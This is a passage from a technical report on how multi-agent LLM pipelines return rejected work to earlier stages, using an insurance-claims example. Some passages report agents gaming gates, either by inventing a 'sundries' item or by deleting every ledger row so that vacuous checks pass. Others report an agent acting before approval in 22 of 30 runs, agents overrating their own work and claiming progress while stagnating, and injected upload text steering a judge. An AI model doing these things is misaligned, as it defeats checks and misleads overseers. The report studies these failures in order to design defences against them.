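| Best of 2025 | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Best prompted model of 2026, short runs | Natural | 67% | 52% |
| Best prompted model of 2026, long runs | Natural | 82% | 39% |
| BLADE, short runs | Natural | 67% | 54% |
| BLADE, long runs | Natural | 59% | 31% |
| BLADE, agents arranged as a pipeline | Injected | 65% | 65% |
| RecordRoute, Who&When Pro | Injected | – | 91% |
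| RecordRoute, TraceElephant | Natural | – | 27% |

In the two rows for prompted models, different models had the best agent and step scores. The long-run scores appear to rest on only 28 failures, so small differences between them mean little.

RecordRoute's two scores show how much the kind of failure matters. The higher score comes from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark for which, according to *ReCast* (2026), researchers put one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. Such errors probably stand out more than natural ones. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports that these runs average only 7.5 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When and 156 in its own collection of natural failures.

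Jiang and colleagues ran SIRCA with five models and found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy at tracing errors. On short runs, the models traced the error to the exact step between 40% and 52% of the time.

The insurer's problem is easier in some ways, because there are four stages to choose from instead of dozens of steps, and the gate has already identified the broken rule. Code can trace a missing amount exactly, so the figures in the table are a better guide to errors of judgement, such as a misread exclusion. The insurer should save what each stage received as well as what it produced. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in the TraceElephant benchmark from full traces, which include the agents' inputs.

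*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that no reader can tell from a transcript alone whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. The remedy is to restore a saved state, change only the suspected part of the history and let the same agent continue. The insurer could do this on a sample of claims by adding the dehumidifier to Extract's saved list and running Match and Assess again. It should also rerun both stages with the list unchanged, because a model that varies from run to run may succeed the second time anyway.

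### Acting on an uncertain diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis wastes a return round, so the router needs to know when to trust one. Suppose a restart takes n stage runs and a return to the suspected stage takes k. Let p be the chance that the return reaches back far enough to include the fault. If it doesn't, the pipeline restarts. The expected cost is

k + (1 − p)n,

which is less than n when p is greater than k/n.

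For a rejected letter, n is 4. Rerunning only Draft is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25%. The threshold is 50% for going back to Assess and 75% for going back to Match. If the diagnosis is right 65% of the time whichever stage it names, the insurer should follow it when it names Draft or Assess and restart when it names Match.

The calculation assumes that the stage at fault produces correct work on its second run and that the gate detects when the return has failed. It also shows that a misdiagnosis wastes less work when the router picks a stage that is too early than when it picks one that is too late. Picking too early reruns a few good stages but still repairs the fault, whereas picking too late wastes the whole round.

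### How PyRUA-DataFarm routes a rejection

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, built a pipeline that sends rejected work to the earliest stage responsible. It turns a short recording of a robot into training data. A coding agent describes the scene, checks that a simulator can reproduce the required skills, and writes a task and a program to control the robot. The simulator runs that program, and a video model makes the result look like real footage. At each stage, the software follows these steps:

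1. The worker submits its output. The software checks that the output fits the schema, names its producer and lists exactly the accepted inputs it builds on.
2. A verifier issues a receipt with a verdict and a digest of the output it examined. The software checks the digest and confirms that the verifier is not the producer.
3. The work moves on only if the receipt is a pass with no failed check. Rejections and abstentions stay in the history and use up budget.
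4. A rejecting receipt may send the failure to the earliest responsible ancestor, meaning the first stage upstream that caused the defect.
5. The software opens a new epoch, or numbered phase of the run. This invalidates the output of the named stage and of every stage that depends on it, and they have to run again.
6. All earlier attempts stay on record, and a separate budget limits the number of returns.

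In the claims pipeline, the receipt that rejects the $3,270 figure from Assess would name Extract and open epoch 2. The lists from epoch 1 could no longer feed into a letter, though an auditor could still read them.

DataFarm also guards against one kind of misdiagnosis by testing the simulator before anyone writes the control program. If the simulator can't reproduce how cloth folds, no program will succeed at folding a towel, and the program will seem to be at fault. The insurer could likewise test its text-recognition software first, since Extract can't list an item that the software has turned into gibberish.

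The pipeline stops for a person only when it needs a fact, a decision or access that it can't get for itself. The agent must then ask concrete questions, and the software rejects a request without any. For the missing policy, the agent could ask "Which policy wording applied on 1 April?" but couldn't just report "unable to proceed".

The experiments measured the cost and quality of the robot data, but not how often a receipt correctly identified the stage at fault. They are evidence that the design works as a whole, but not that it routes rejected work accurately.

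### Separating the recommendation from the permission

A model that chooses the route can choose badly, or a customer's text can influence it. QuantHarness, a system that turns trading ideas into tested programs, therefore separates recommending a route from permitting it. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a model called the Judge that reviews each finished program and can recommend accepting it, giving up, or returning to a particular earlier stage.

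The recommendation takes effect only if a guard approves it. The guard checks whether the route is allowed and whether the target stage has the files and evidence it needs. If both checks pass, the software updates the run's state, and the affected later stages run again. The insurer's guard could have a short list of permitted routes, with none from a rejection straight to payment. A sentence hidden in an upload might still lead the Judge to recommend that route, but the guard would block it.

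Mao and colleagues tested a related check by swapping the program after the Judge had approved it. The software caught all 14 swaps by comparing the program's identity with the approved one. Without that comparison, all 14 replacements became final. The comparison does not show whether the Judge blamed the right stage, and these tests did not examine that.

The Graph Harness, a design without experimental results, leaves the model even less choice. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) requires the program to retry the stage, then change its configuration, then make a new plan, without skipping a step. Wei also excludes returns to parent stages because they make a run harder to predict and verify. For the dropped item, the program would have to retry and reconfigure Assess before it could do anything about Extract. A guard with a list of permitted returns seems a better fit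 for a pipeline whose stages are known in advance.

### What to send back

A rejection message can contain more or less detail. For the missing dehumidifier, the options are:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Rejected |
| Failed rule | The amounts must add up to the total on the form |
| Offending value | The items come to $3,770 and the form has $4,000; no item comes from page 6 |
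| Suggested fix | Read page 6 again and look for an invoice |

Extract can only guess again if the message contains just a verdict. It needs the rule to identify what to check and the value to identify where to look. A suggested fix helps most when it is right, but a bad one does harm. For example, "Add an item for $230" would encourage Extract to invent one, and the new list would pass the sum check. The message should point to evidence in the documents and leave the answer to Extract. Detailed messages also make a check easier to game.

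A message that goes back several stages needs translating. Extract can't use "The payable sum should be $3,500" because it doesn't have the deductible, so the router should restate the problem as a breach of Extract's own contract.

Messages from a model judge need checking as well, since the judge may object to something the worker never wrote. SIRCA's record of a complaint contains the problem, the wrong content, the expected response and quotations, and software confirms that each quotation appears in the run. The insurer could require its judge to quote the sentence it objects to, and have code look for that sentence in the letter.

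The *LLM with Guardrails* recipe in the documentation for Conductor, a workflow engine, shows a complete exchange. The judge returns a list of violations and a specific repair instruction. A second model call receives the policy, the draft and the instruction, and must change only what the instruction covers. If the repaired draft also fails, the workflow stops and returns a named error. The limit on changes matters because a rerun can lose correct work. For Extract, code can enforce the limit by comparing the new list with the old one and rejecting it if an item has disappeared without a reason.

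### Whether feedback helps a model correct itself

Workers need outside feedback because models are poor at finding their own mistakes. The best-known early evidence is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2024 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, which found that accuracy tended to stay the same or fall when models reviewed their own reasoning without outside help. Zhang, Ma and colleagues cite the paper as a reason for using separate verifiers.

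Those models are old, but later work somewhat supports the same conclusion. The weak model in *Detection Is Not Enough* gained very little from retrying its flagged answers, and Anthropic's engineer found that agents judged their own work too generously.

Part of the difficulty may be that a model's answers leave out information present in its internal activations. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of seven small open models while the models read failed runs. On short runs, a probe on Qwen 7B found the failing step 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about self-correction, because the probes were trained on labelled failures and the transcripts came from other agents.

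Feedback from outside the model has a better record. In DataFarm, the agent that writes the control program receives a verdict on each trial run, but it can't read the judge's code or run the final tests. The researchers tried six combinations of models and agent software on three tasks, and all six eventually produced five accepted simulations per task. The cheapest combination needed extra instructions from the researchers on two tasks. The researchers didn't test any combination without verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the verdicts contributed.

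One of the tasks, beating a drum, also shows the limits of such feedback. A reviewer rejected the first five simulations from Claude Opus 5.5 because the robot's joints moved too fast, and the agent repaired them. When GPT-6.1 Sol did the task, the review didn't include a test of joint speed, and the joints moved too fast in four of its five accepted simulations.

DataFarm, QuantHarness and Conductor's recipe all send feedback to the worker, but none of them compares a blind retry with an informed one on the same work. The insurer could do so by taking 200 rejected lists with known answers and retrying each one twice, once with only the verdict and once with the rule and the offending value. It should count the items each retry loses as well as the errors it repairs. Detail probably helps most when it gives the worker new information, such as "no item comes from page 6", rather than general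 advice like "check your work carefully".

### Clearing out stale results

Returning work to an earlier stage leaves in place any results that depend on the rejected version. Suppose Extract's second list puts the dehumidifier third and moves the dishwasher from third to fourth. Match's old output still links item 3 to the appliance clause. If Assess combines the new list with the old links, it applies that clause to the dehumidifier hire, and every field is still valid.

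Epoch numbers prevent this if the gate never combines outputs from different epochs. The insurer can also store a digest of each stage's inputs. If a stage's inputs, prompt and model haven't changed since its last accepted run, the pipeline can reuse the output from that run.

Stale results can also remain in a model's context. If a program appends the rejected list and message from each return round, the worker gets a growing pile of contradictory material. Mao and colleagues tested this by leaving superseded and rejected decisions in the context alongside the accepted one. The agent used invalid information in 11 of 30 runs, and in none when the software supplied only what was still valid. The researchers had planted the old decisions, so 11 in 30 is not a natural error rate. Filtering out invalid information made little difference in ordinary runs, where 25 of 30 first programs were correct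 with it and 23 without it.

Wei would keep the history of failures away from workers unless a new plan includes it. That prevents contamination, but a worker with no record of its last attempt may well repeat it. QuantHarness passes on the feedback relevant to the current stage. For Extract, this could mean passing on the uploaded pages, the contract, the latest rejection and the previous list, marked as rejected. The older attempts can stay in the log.

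### Payments and letters

Software can discard a stale list when work is rejected, but it can't undo actions outside the pipeline, such as sending a letter. Suppose the insurer pays each claim as soon as Assess finishes, and only the gate after Draft compares the result with the form. The pipeline pays $3,270, then the gate finds that the dehumidifier is missing and sends the claim back to Extract. The second round correctly calculates $3,500 and pays that too, so the customer receives $6,770 in total.

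The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and carry out the request only once. The key should identify the event, such as "settlement of claim 1042". If it included the attempt number, the system would treat every attempt as a new payment.

A key alone doesn't solve the insurer's problem. If the second request has the same key, the payment system ignores or refuses it, and the customer remains $230 short. If it has a new key, the customer gets both payments. The pipeline also needs a compensating action, a step that corrects the effect of an earlier one. Here, code subtracts what the insurer has already paid from what it owes and pays the remaining $230 under a separate key. Compensation can also fail, as Wei notes. After an overpayment, for example, the compensating action would be a request for a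 refund, which the customer might refuse.

Crashes also cause duplicates. The payment system may accept a request just before the connection drops, so the pipeline never receives the confirmation. DataFarm records each attempt in advance, and after a crash it resumes paid jobs by their recorded numbers and never resubmits them. A lock stops two copies of the same run from working at once. The insurer should likewise save the key before it sends a payment, and use it to look up the payment before retrying.

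It is better still to have nothing to undo, so payment and posting should wait until every gate that could send the claim back has passed it. Reading a policy file and drafting a letter can happen at any time, because rereading is harmless and a new draft can replace an old one. In the claims pipeline, Draft would only save the letter, and ordinary code would pay the claim and post the letter after the last gate.

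Telling an agent to wait for approval doesn't reliably stop it from acting early. In another of QuantHarness's tests, the agent could avoid a delay by asking to build its data files before it had approval, and it did so in 22 of 30 runs. The software blocked all 22 requests, but with the check switched off, all 22 went through and created files. The insurer should therefore keep the payment and mailing tools out of reach of all four stages. The code that uses those tools should also confirm that the letter's digest matches the one the last gate passed, in case a return round has replaced the letter since.

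## Making sure the loop stops

When the pipeline returns a claim to Extract, the stages that run again may have used up their attempts in the previous round, so the program has to restore them. Because of this reset, a claim can loop forever even though every stage has a limit on attempts.

### How a loop with limits can run forever

Suppose each stage may make three attempts and send work back once. When a stage sends work back, the program resets both counts for the other stages that have to run again. One invoice lists only "Equipment hire 230.00", but the customer wrote on the web form that the equipment was a dehumidifier.

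1. Extract copies the invoice's wording. The gate after Match finds "equipment hire" too vague to link to a clause and returns the list to Extract. Match has now used its one return.
2. Extract changes the description to "dehumidifier hire", and Match's new output passes.
3. The gate after Assess requires every description to agree with the invoice, so it returns the list to Extract. Assess has now used its one return. Match has to run again, so the program restores Match's return.
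4. Extract changes the description back to "equipment hire". The gate after Match rejects it and uses the restored return. Assess will have to run again, so the program restores its return too, and the claim is back at step 2.

No stage ever exceeds its limit. Whenever one of the two gates needs to send the list back, its counter shows one return left.

Bhardwaj and colleagues restore the attempts, because Extract might otherwise have none left for the repair, but they set one limit, R, on the number of return rounds in the whole run. Every return uses one round, whichever stage starts it, and nothing restores the rounds. With R = 2, the claim in the example stops at step 4, because that would be the third return. Their software won't start a pipeline that allows returns without such a limit, or whose stages give different values for it.

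### Why one limit for the whole run is enough

The proof uses two numbers, the returns left in the run and the attempts left in the current round. With three attempts per stage and R = 2, the claims pipeline starts with 2 returns and 12 attempts.

1. Each attempt lowers the attempts left by one and doesn't change the returns left. A round can therefore contain at most 12 attempts.
2. Each return lowers the returns left by one. It may raise the attempts left again, but never above 12.
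3. Nothing raises the returns left. After two returns the number is zero, and the program refuses any more.
4. The run therefore has at most three rounds, with at most 12 attempts in each.

The pair of numbers falls in lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order. The returns left are compared first, and the attempts left matter only when the returns are equal. Every attempt and every return lowers the pair, and a pair of non-negative whole numbers can't keep falling forever. The program also takes steps that change neither number, such as starting a stage, but each stage starts at most once per round.

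If stage i may make mᵢ attempts, the general bound is

attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

For the claims pipeline this gives 3 × 12 = 36 attempts, compared with 12 if it allows no returns.

The theorem has two further conditions. Every run of a worker or gate must end, so each needs a time limit. The pipeline also must not be waiting for a person, because a limit on attempts can't make a person answer.

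The pipeline reaches 36 only if every stage needs all three attempts in every round and the gate after Draft sends the claim back to Extract both times. If that gate sends it back to Assess instead, only Assess and Draft run again, and the maximum falls to 12 + 6 + 6 = 24. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the looser bound of 36 because an operator can calculate it from the configuration before the run, without working out which stages each return would affect.

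A typical claim needs far fewer attempts than the maximum. With the error rates used earlier, each stage needs about 1.14 attempts on average, so most claims take four or five in total. If each attempt is limited to five minutes, the insurer knows from the bound that no claim can keep the pipeline busy for more than three hours. Raising R from 2 to 5 would double that limit to six hours, and the extra attempts would also let more bad work through.

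Theory gives a reason to settle for a simple bound. In van der Aalst's workflow nets, restoring a spent limit corresponds to a "reset arc". For nets with reset arcs, no general procedure can decide whether every case can finish properly. A procedure can decide whether such a net stops, but the insurer still wouldn't know from the answer whether a claim stops after 36 attempts or 36,000.

### Keeping the count after a crash

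The number of returns used has to survive a restart. If the program keeps it only in memory and the server crashes during the second return round, the count resets to zero and the claim gets two more rounds. If the claim itself causes the crash, for example because it contains an enormous scan, this can go on forever.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore write each return to a permanent log before the earlier stage runs, and count the log entries whenever the program needs the number of returns. To check whether their tests would catch a violation of this rule, they replaced the log with a counter in memory. The relevant test never finished, instead of reporting a failure.

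A limit can also be declared but never enforced. The researchers found this six times in their own work, so the insurer should test each limit by running a claim that is certain to reach it.

### Why the Graph Harness excludes returns

Wei's Graph Harness avoids endless loops by never reopening a finished stage. Once a stage has succeeded or failed for good, or the program has cancelled or skipped it, its state is permanent. A stage with a time limit of τ per attempt and b retries can run for at most τ × (b + 1). Since the plan has a fixed number of stages and each can change state only a limited number of times, the run has to end.

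Returning work to an earlier stage would undermine this proof because a finished stage would start changing state again, so Bhardwaj and colleagues needed a different argument. Both designs give the same limit on attempts for a single round, so the factor R + 1 comes from allowing returns.

Wei supports the stricter design with a survey of 70 open-source agent projects. Runaway recovery loops appeared in three of the four projects that route work through a flexible graph, and in none of the seven built as state machines, which fix the permitted transitions in advance. The groups are small, and Wei calls the classification subjective, so this is weak evidence that flexible routing causes such loops.

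The stricter rule would be awkward for the insurer because the Graph Harness can't reopen Extract if the gate after Assess detects that the dehumidifier is missing. It has to exhaust the local remedies and then create a new version of the plan. The termination proof covers only one version, so bounding the whole run also requires a limit on the number of versions, which would serve the same purpose as R.

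### Unbounded loops in real projects

Unbounded loops also occur in published code. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 Python agent projects on GitHub, each written with one of eight common frameworks. Their program looked for paths that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. It reported 74 such paths, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reviewing the code.

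| What can repeat without a limit | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejection | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher because the program reports only loops that are visible in the structure of the code and leaves out loops that simply make no progress. However, the 68 failures are places where the code permits an endless loop, whether or not one has ever happened there.

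LiteRAG's planner keeps requesting a plan from a model until one parses and passes a check. The code discards parser errors and repeats the same request after each rejection, with no limit on the number of requests, the time or the tokens. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for real output and calls the model again. Each repetition lengthens the conversation, so the next call uses more tokens.

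The frameworks in the study offer built-in limits, such as a maximum number of turns. Some developers leave them out or switch them off, and others put them in the wrong place. Suppose Extract is an agent that may make 20 tool calls per attempt. If its gate rejects the list, the program starts a new attempt and resets the count to zero, so the limit doesn't restrict the number of attempts. Hou and colleagues therefore accept a limit only if it covers the path that repeats. An exit that depends on the model's reply doesn't count either, since the model may never give that reply.

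The claims pipeline needs limits on tool calls per attempt, attempts per stage and return rounds per run. Together they allow at most 36 × 20 = 720 tool calls for one claim.

### Why a loop stalls

A limit ends a stalled loop but doesn't explain it. There are five common causes, and they need different remedies.

| Cause | In the claims pipeline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can satisfy the contract | An amount is illegible, and the contract doesn't allow null | Change the contract or ask the customer |
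| Two gates make conflicting demands | One gate rejects "equipment hire" and another rejects "dehumidifier hire" | Change one of the rules |
| A gate rejects good work | Extract correctly writes 3 April, but the gate reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March | Repair the gate |
| A handoff loses information | Assess never receives the currency | Repair the handoff |
| The worker isn't able enough | Extract can't read handwriting that a person can read | Use a stronger model or a person |

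More attempts sometimes help when the worker is weak, or when a model judge has rejected good work and may change its verdict. In the other cases, more attempts mostly waste money. *What happens when an AI agent gets stuck in an infinite loop* describes an example of lost information. A program didn't check for empty values in a template, so its agent never received important details of the investigation it was working on. The agent kept calling tools without making progress until the run aborted.

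#### Stalls in a 28-stage pipeline

*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) describes a much longer pipeline where a model invents a search algorithm and proves how fast it is. The 28 stages include the design, a measure of the algorithm's progress, and a series of proofs. Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, gates the formal stages and returns error messages to the model.

The number of attempts allowed at a stage depends on how many times the pipeline has visited it. The pipeline gets 3 attempts on the first visit, then 3, 6, 3, 3, 6 and 12 on the next six. When a stage uses up its allowance, the pipeline goes back one stage, and further back after each later failure. It starts again from the beginning after 100 attempts in a row that get no further than its best point so far, or sooner if it reaches a separate cap on attempts.

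With leading models, 12 of 15 runs finished. All 12 failed at first on the stage that checks some properties of the constants in the proof, and they took 81 attempts at it altogether, or about seven per run. The reasons were mostly technical, such as the form in which the constants appeared.

Three other runs, two with Claude Fable 5.1 and one with the weaker Claude Sonnet, got stuck trying to prove a bound on certain probabilities. The bound was false for the algorithms the models had designed, so no proof could have passed. Sonnet had already needed between 54 and about 1,000 attempts for most of the earlier stages. Two of the three runs continued for thousands of rounds after reaching their furthest stage, so a pipeline needs a limit on the whole run even if it has rules for going back.

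The open-weight models got stuck for a different reason. In two runs, they had to prove that their algorithm wasn't simply random search. The claim was true, but the models couldn't prove it in 13 batches of 256 samples in one run and 24 in the other (3,328 and 6,144 candidate proofs).

An operator would see much the same log in both situations, with one stage failing over and over. Repeated failures by Extract don't show that an invoice is illegible, just as a thousand proofs rejected by Lean don't show that the statement is false.

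The insurer can often find out by giving the same input to a stronger model or a person. If they produce a correct list that passes, Extract was the problem. If they produce a correct list that fails, the gate or the contract is at fault. If they can't produce a correct list, the information is probably missing. Trying this on a few stalled claims costs far less than raising the limit for all of them.

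### Detecting a stall early

The simplest detectors look for exact repetition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that computes a hash of each tool call from the tool's name and arguments. If the same hash occurs three times in the last 20 calls, the program skips the call and warns the agent. A model can ignore a warning, so if the agent makes the same call again, the program pauses and asks the user whether to allow it.

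PraisonAI's *Loop Detection*, the documentation for another agent framework, describes detectors for two more patterns: calls that keep returning the same result, and two calls that alternate. The framework first warns the agent and then blocks it.

For the claims pipeline, the insurer could store a hash of the list after each rejection, along with the rule that failed and the offending value. Code should first put the list into a standard order, so that moving an item doesn't make an old list look new. The log for the hired equipment would look like this:

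| Round | Description | Rejected after | Failed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Equipment hire | Match | The description must identify a clause |
| Return 1 | Dehumidifier hire | Assess | The description must agree with the invoice |
| Return 2 | Equipment hire | Match | The description must identify a clause |

The description changes every time, but the list from the second return is the same as the original. Catching this cycle therefore requires comparing each list with all earlier lists, not just the previous one. The limit R = 2 would stop the claim at about the same point, but the log also shows which two rules conflict.

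Comparing hashes won't catch a worker that keeps changing irrelevant details. Extract might reword a description on every attempt and never add the missing item. Each list would have a new hash, but the log would show the same rule failing by the same $230, so it helps to track the failed rules too. If their number falls from four to two to one, the loop is probably making progress.

The fingerprint should include the version of the gate and of its reference data, because a repeated list isn't always a stall. If a person corrects the clause table, a list that failed yesterday may rightly pass today.

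### What early detection saves

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much work a detector can save. They used a task in which a worker had to repair records with missing checksums, with a limit of ten attempts. Their program also stopped after three attempts in a row without progress. They made the worker stall at different points:

| Useful attempts before the stall | Attempts used | Attempts saved |
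|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |

A worker that never made progress wasted three attempts instead of ten. The researchers measured a median of 48.3 seconds for a real model's turn, so this would save nearly six minutes. All four results matched the prediction exactly, but the worker was a simple program with a fixed rate of repair. The experiment therefore tests the counting but does not test how well the detector recognises a stalled language model.

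An earlier version of this detector always failed for workers that ran as separate processes, because it compared the files with a snapshot that was never updated. A developer can notice such a fault only by making a worker stall on purpose.

A window of three attempts would never save the insurer anything within a stage, because each stage allows only three attempts. Comparing whole return rounds would be more useful. If a round ends with the same rule failing on the same value, the program could refuse the next round and save up to 12 attempts.

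A short window also stops some claims that would have succeeded. The gate rejects half of all attempts at the handwritten invoices discussed earlier, so even a worker whose attempts are independent has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. The program should respond to a suspected stall by changing something, such as the model or the input, or by asking a person.

### When a loop mistakes stagnation for progress

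A detector needs a more trustworthy measure of progress than the worker's own account. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) ran an agent for 54 cycles on an open-ended task whose outcome depended on simulated users. The agent couldn't access the simulator. It claimed an improvement in every cycle, but in 56% of cycles the measured result stayed the same or got worse.

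The researchers kept the agent the same and changed who decided whether to accept its work. When the agent judged itself, it accepted everything, and later changes made its best result 19% worse. A strong model judge that read the work, the changes and its own earlier verdicts did better, but 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. Such a judge can fail to detect a stall, and it can also cause one by rejecting good work.

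The judge's false accepts disappeared on another task, where the work contained the evidence of success, so the information available to the judge seems to have mattered more than its ability. Another variant supports this. When the evaluator with access to the simulated users gave the agent only its verdict, without the measurements, the agent did about as well as with full feedback, averaging 110 compared with 113. This is a small pilot with simulated users, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

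The insurer's task is easier because much of a claim can be checked against documents. The gate can measure progress as the difference between the sum of the item amounts and the form's total, or as the number of pages Extract hasn't accounted for.

### What to do when the budget runs out

The program must not pass a claim just because it has reached its limit on attempts. Instead, the program can stop, deliver a reduced result or hand the claim to a person. Accepting the last attempt would let claims through the gate after enough failures, and these would mostly be the hardest claims.

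**Stopping** is enough when nobody is waiting for the result, or when someone can easily restart the job. The record should distinguish a claim that ran out of attempts from one that a gate couldn't judge, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do by using separate outcomes. They also once had a loop that used its whole budget on every run because the agent process returned nothing. The limit stopped each run, but the log didn't show the cause. The insurer should therefore record what each worker returned as well as the verdict.

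**Delivering a reduced result** means completing the part that is certain and saying clearly what is missing. If only the dehumidifier hire charge is unresolved, the insurer could pay $3,270 for the other four items and tell the customer that it is still reviewing the charge. It would pay the remaining $230 later, without applying the deductible again. The faulty letter at the start of this example offered the same $3,270, but the customer had no way of knowing that something was missing.

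A partial letter needs its own contract and gate. For example, the gate would check that every item is either in the payment or on the list of items under review. This option works only if the open question can't reduce the rest of the payment. If the insurer doubts whether the policy covers burst pipes at all, it shouldn't pay part of the claim.

**Handing the claim to a person** works best if the program saves some of its budget for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues take this reserve out of the declared limit instead of adding it. If a claim's limit is 30 minutes and the reserve is two, the workers must finish within 28, and the program uses the rest to write a handoff. Their software never interrupts a gate, because an unfinished check gives no verdict, so the run can exceed its time limit by up to the length of the last check.

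The handoff should give the reviewer the latest list (marked as rejected), the rule it failed, the relevant pages and a short history of previous attempts. It should also include a question the reviewer can answer, such as "Is the hired equipment on page 6 the dehumidifier on the form?"

### The load on reviewers

Every limit on the pipeline sends work to someone. In the earlier example with 50 impossible claims in 1,000, the number of claims still blocked after Extract depends on how many attempts it gets. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per claim, the illustrative figures are:

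| Attempts allowed | Claims for reviewers | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 31 hours |
| 3 | 26 | 6.5 hours |
| 9 | 7 | under 2 hours |

Allowing three attempts instead of one saves more than 24 hours of reviewing, while allowing nine instead of three saves less than five more hours. Staff who look only at the length of their queue would still prefer nine, even though more wrong lists get through. The insurer should weigh those errors against the reviewing time when it sets the limit, and account for the claims that the other three stages will send to the same people.

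The queue can also grow suddenly. If a new version of a gate rejects every invoice from one large plumbing firm, hundreds of claims will run out of attempts for the same reason. Reviewing them one at a time would waste time, and tired reviewers may start approving claims without reading them. The program should group stopped claims by the rule that failed, so that one person can repair the gate and release the whole group back to the pipeline.

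Reviewers can also become part of a loop. tianpan.co's *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars* (2026) describes two agents that each wait for a different person's approval, while each person needs a fact that only the other agent can produce. At the insurer, this could happen when one burst pipe damages two flats and each claim's reviewer waits for the other claim to establish the cause. No model is running, so neither claim uses any attempts, and a limit on attempts won't stop them. The program can detect the deadlock if each waiting claim records what it is waiting for.

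Waiting for people therefore needs its own time limit. Wei's design gives every human step a deadline, and the program cancels the step if the deadline passes. A missed deadline should never count as approval. For the insurer, passing the claim to another reviewer and then to a supervisor would be better than cancelling the step, since the customer still needs an answer.

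## How return loops are gamed, and what prevents it

Repeated attempts can get bad work past a gate by chance, whereas gaming occurs when a worker responds to the gate with a change that satisfies the check without doing the job. Suppose the gate rejects Extract's output with a message that its items total $230 less than the form. The loop has worked if Extract then rereads page 6 and finds the dehumidifier invoice, but Extract has gamed the gate if it just adds an item called "sundries, $230".

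A worker can game a return loop without intent, because the rejection message becomes part of its prompt and an invented item can fit that prompt as well as a real one.

Error rates measured on ordinary mistakes no longer hold when a worker adapts to the gate. Aksu's odds calculation assumes that the gate is equally likely to accept a wrong answer however the worker produced it. Suppose the gate after Extract passes 20% of ordinary wrong lists but every wrong list that Extract has fitted to the check. If half the wrong lists are fitted, the gate passes 60% of all wrong lists, and the share of accepted lists that are wrong rises from 2.3% to 6.6%.

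### Vacuous passes

The easiest way for a stage to satisfy a rule about every item is to drop the items that would break it. Suppose the gate after Match requires every item to have a clause that exists in the policy. If Match can't find a clause for the dehumidifier and drops that item, the other four items pass, and so would an empty list.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate vacuous if its condition holds when the worker's files are missing or empty, a fault they found in 47 gates that had already passed review. One of these gates, for a set of accounts that didn't balance, required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions. The prompt included an instruction not to delete rows, but no code enforced it, so the quickest way to pass the gate was to delete every row.

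Reviewers miss this fault because each condition is correct by itself. However, a statement about every member of a list is true when the list is empty. In code, the fault takes two forms. A program may test each item inside a loop, so no test runs on an empty list. Or it may collect the items that fail and require that collection to be empty, which looks like a test that always runs. The first scanner that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote to find vacuous tests detected only one of the two forms.

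A gate's own search can also leave it with nothing to check. Another gate in the catalogue was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a file of known law reports, then checked each citation that matched. An invented citation to a report missing from the file didn't match, so the gate passed the document without checking it. The insurer would make the same mistake if its gate searched the letter only for clause numbers that exist in the policy, because it would miss an invented clause 14.7. The gate should search for anything that looks like a clause number, then look it up in the policy.

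The remedy is to require that the items are present before checking anything else about them. Requiring a non-empty list is too weak, because Match could still drop one item out of five. The contract's invariant that no item disappears without a reason prevents this. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the accounting gate similarly, by recording the original transaction numbers and checking that none had disappeared.

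Such a requirement can also be too strict. If the insurer required an item from every uploaded page, the gate would reject any claim that included photographs of the damage.

### Self-attested passes and filler

A check is self-attested if the worker controls the value that the check examines. To avoid this, the contract for Extract's output has ordinary code fill in the form's total. The problem is easier to overlook with other values in the contract, such as the set of uploaded pages and the version number. The gate checks that each uploaded page is the source of an item or appears in the list of pages without items. If the gate takes the set of uploaded pages from Extract's own output, Extract can leave out page 6 entirely and still pass. If Extract writes the version number and the gate uses it to select the rules, an old number could select an older, looser contract.

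The gate has to get each value from a source the worker can't write to, such as the upload folder for the pages and the pipeline's configuration for the version number. A rule against missing values doesn't help here, because no values are missing.

This fault is hard to see in code. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own software required a gate to give a reason for every pass. To check that the reason wasn't blank, the program called the reason object's own text-trimming function. A gate could get a blank reason accepted by returning an object whose trimming function always returned "looks-fine". They fixed the check by calling the programming language's own trimming function instead.

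In another example, a test for an installation program replaced the real system with a stand-in that accepted every installation. Many real systems refuse the kind of installation the program attempted, so the test passed while the program failed for users. The insurer could make the same mistake by testing its payment code against a simulated payment system that never refuses a duplicate.

Required text fields have a related weakness, since a worker can fill them with something that has the right form and no content. Extract might give "not legible" as the reason for a null amount because that is easier than reading a difficult scan. A minimum length would only produce longer filler. It works better to allow a short list of reasons and attach a check to each one:

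| Reason | Check |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of item 2 | Code compares the invoice numbers, amounts and source passages of the two items |
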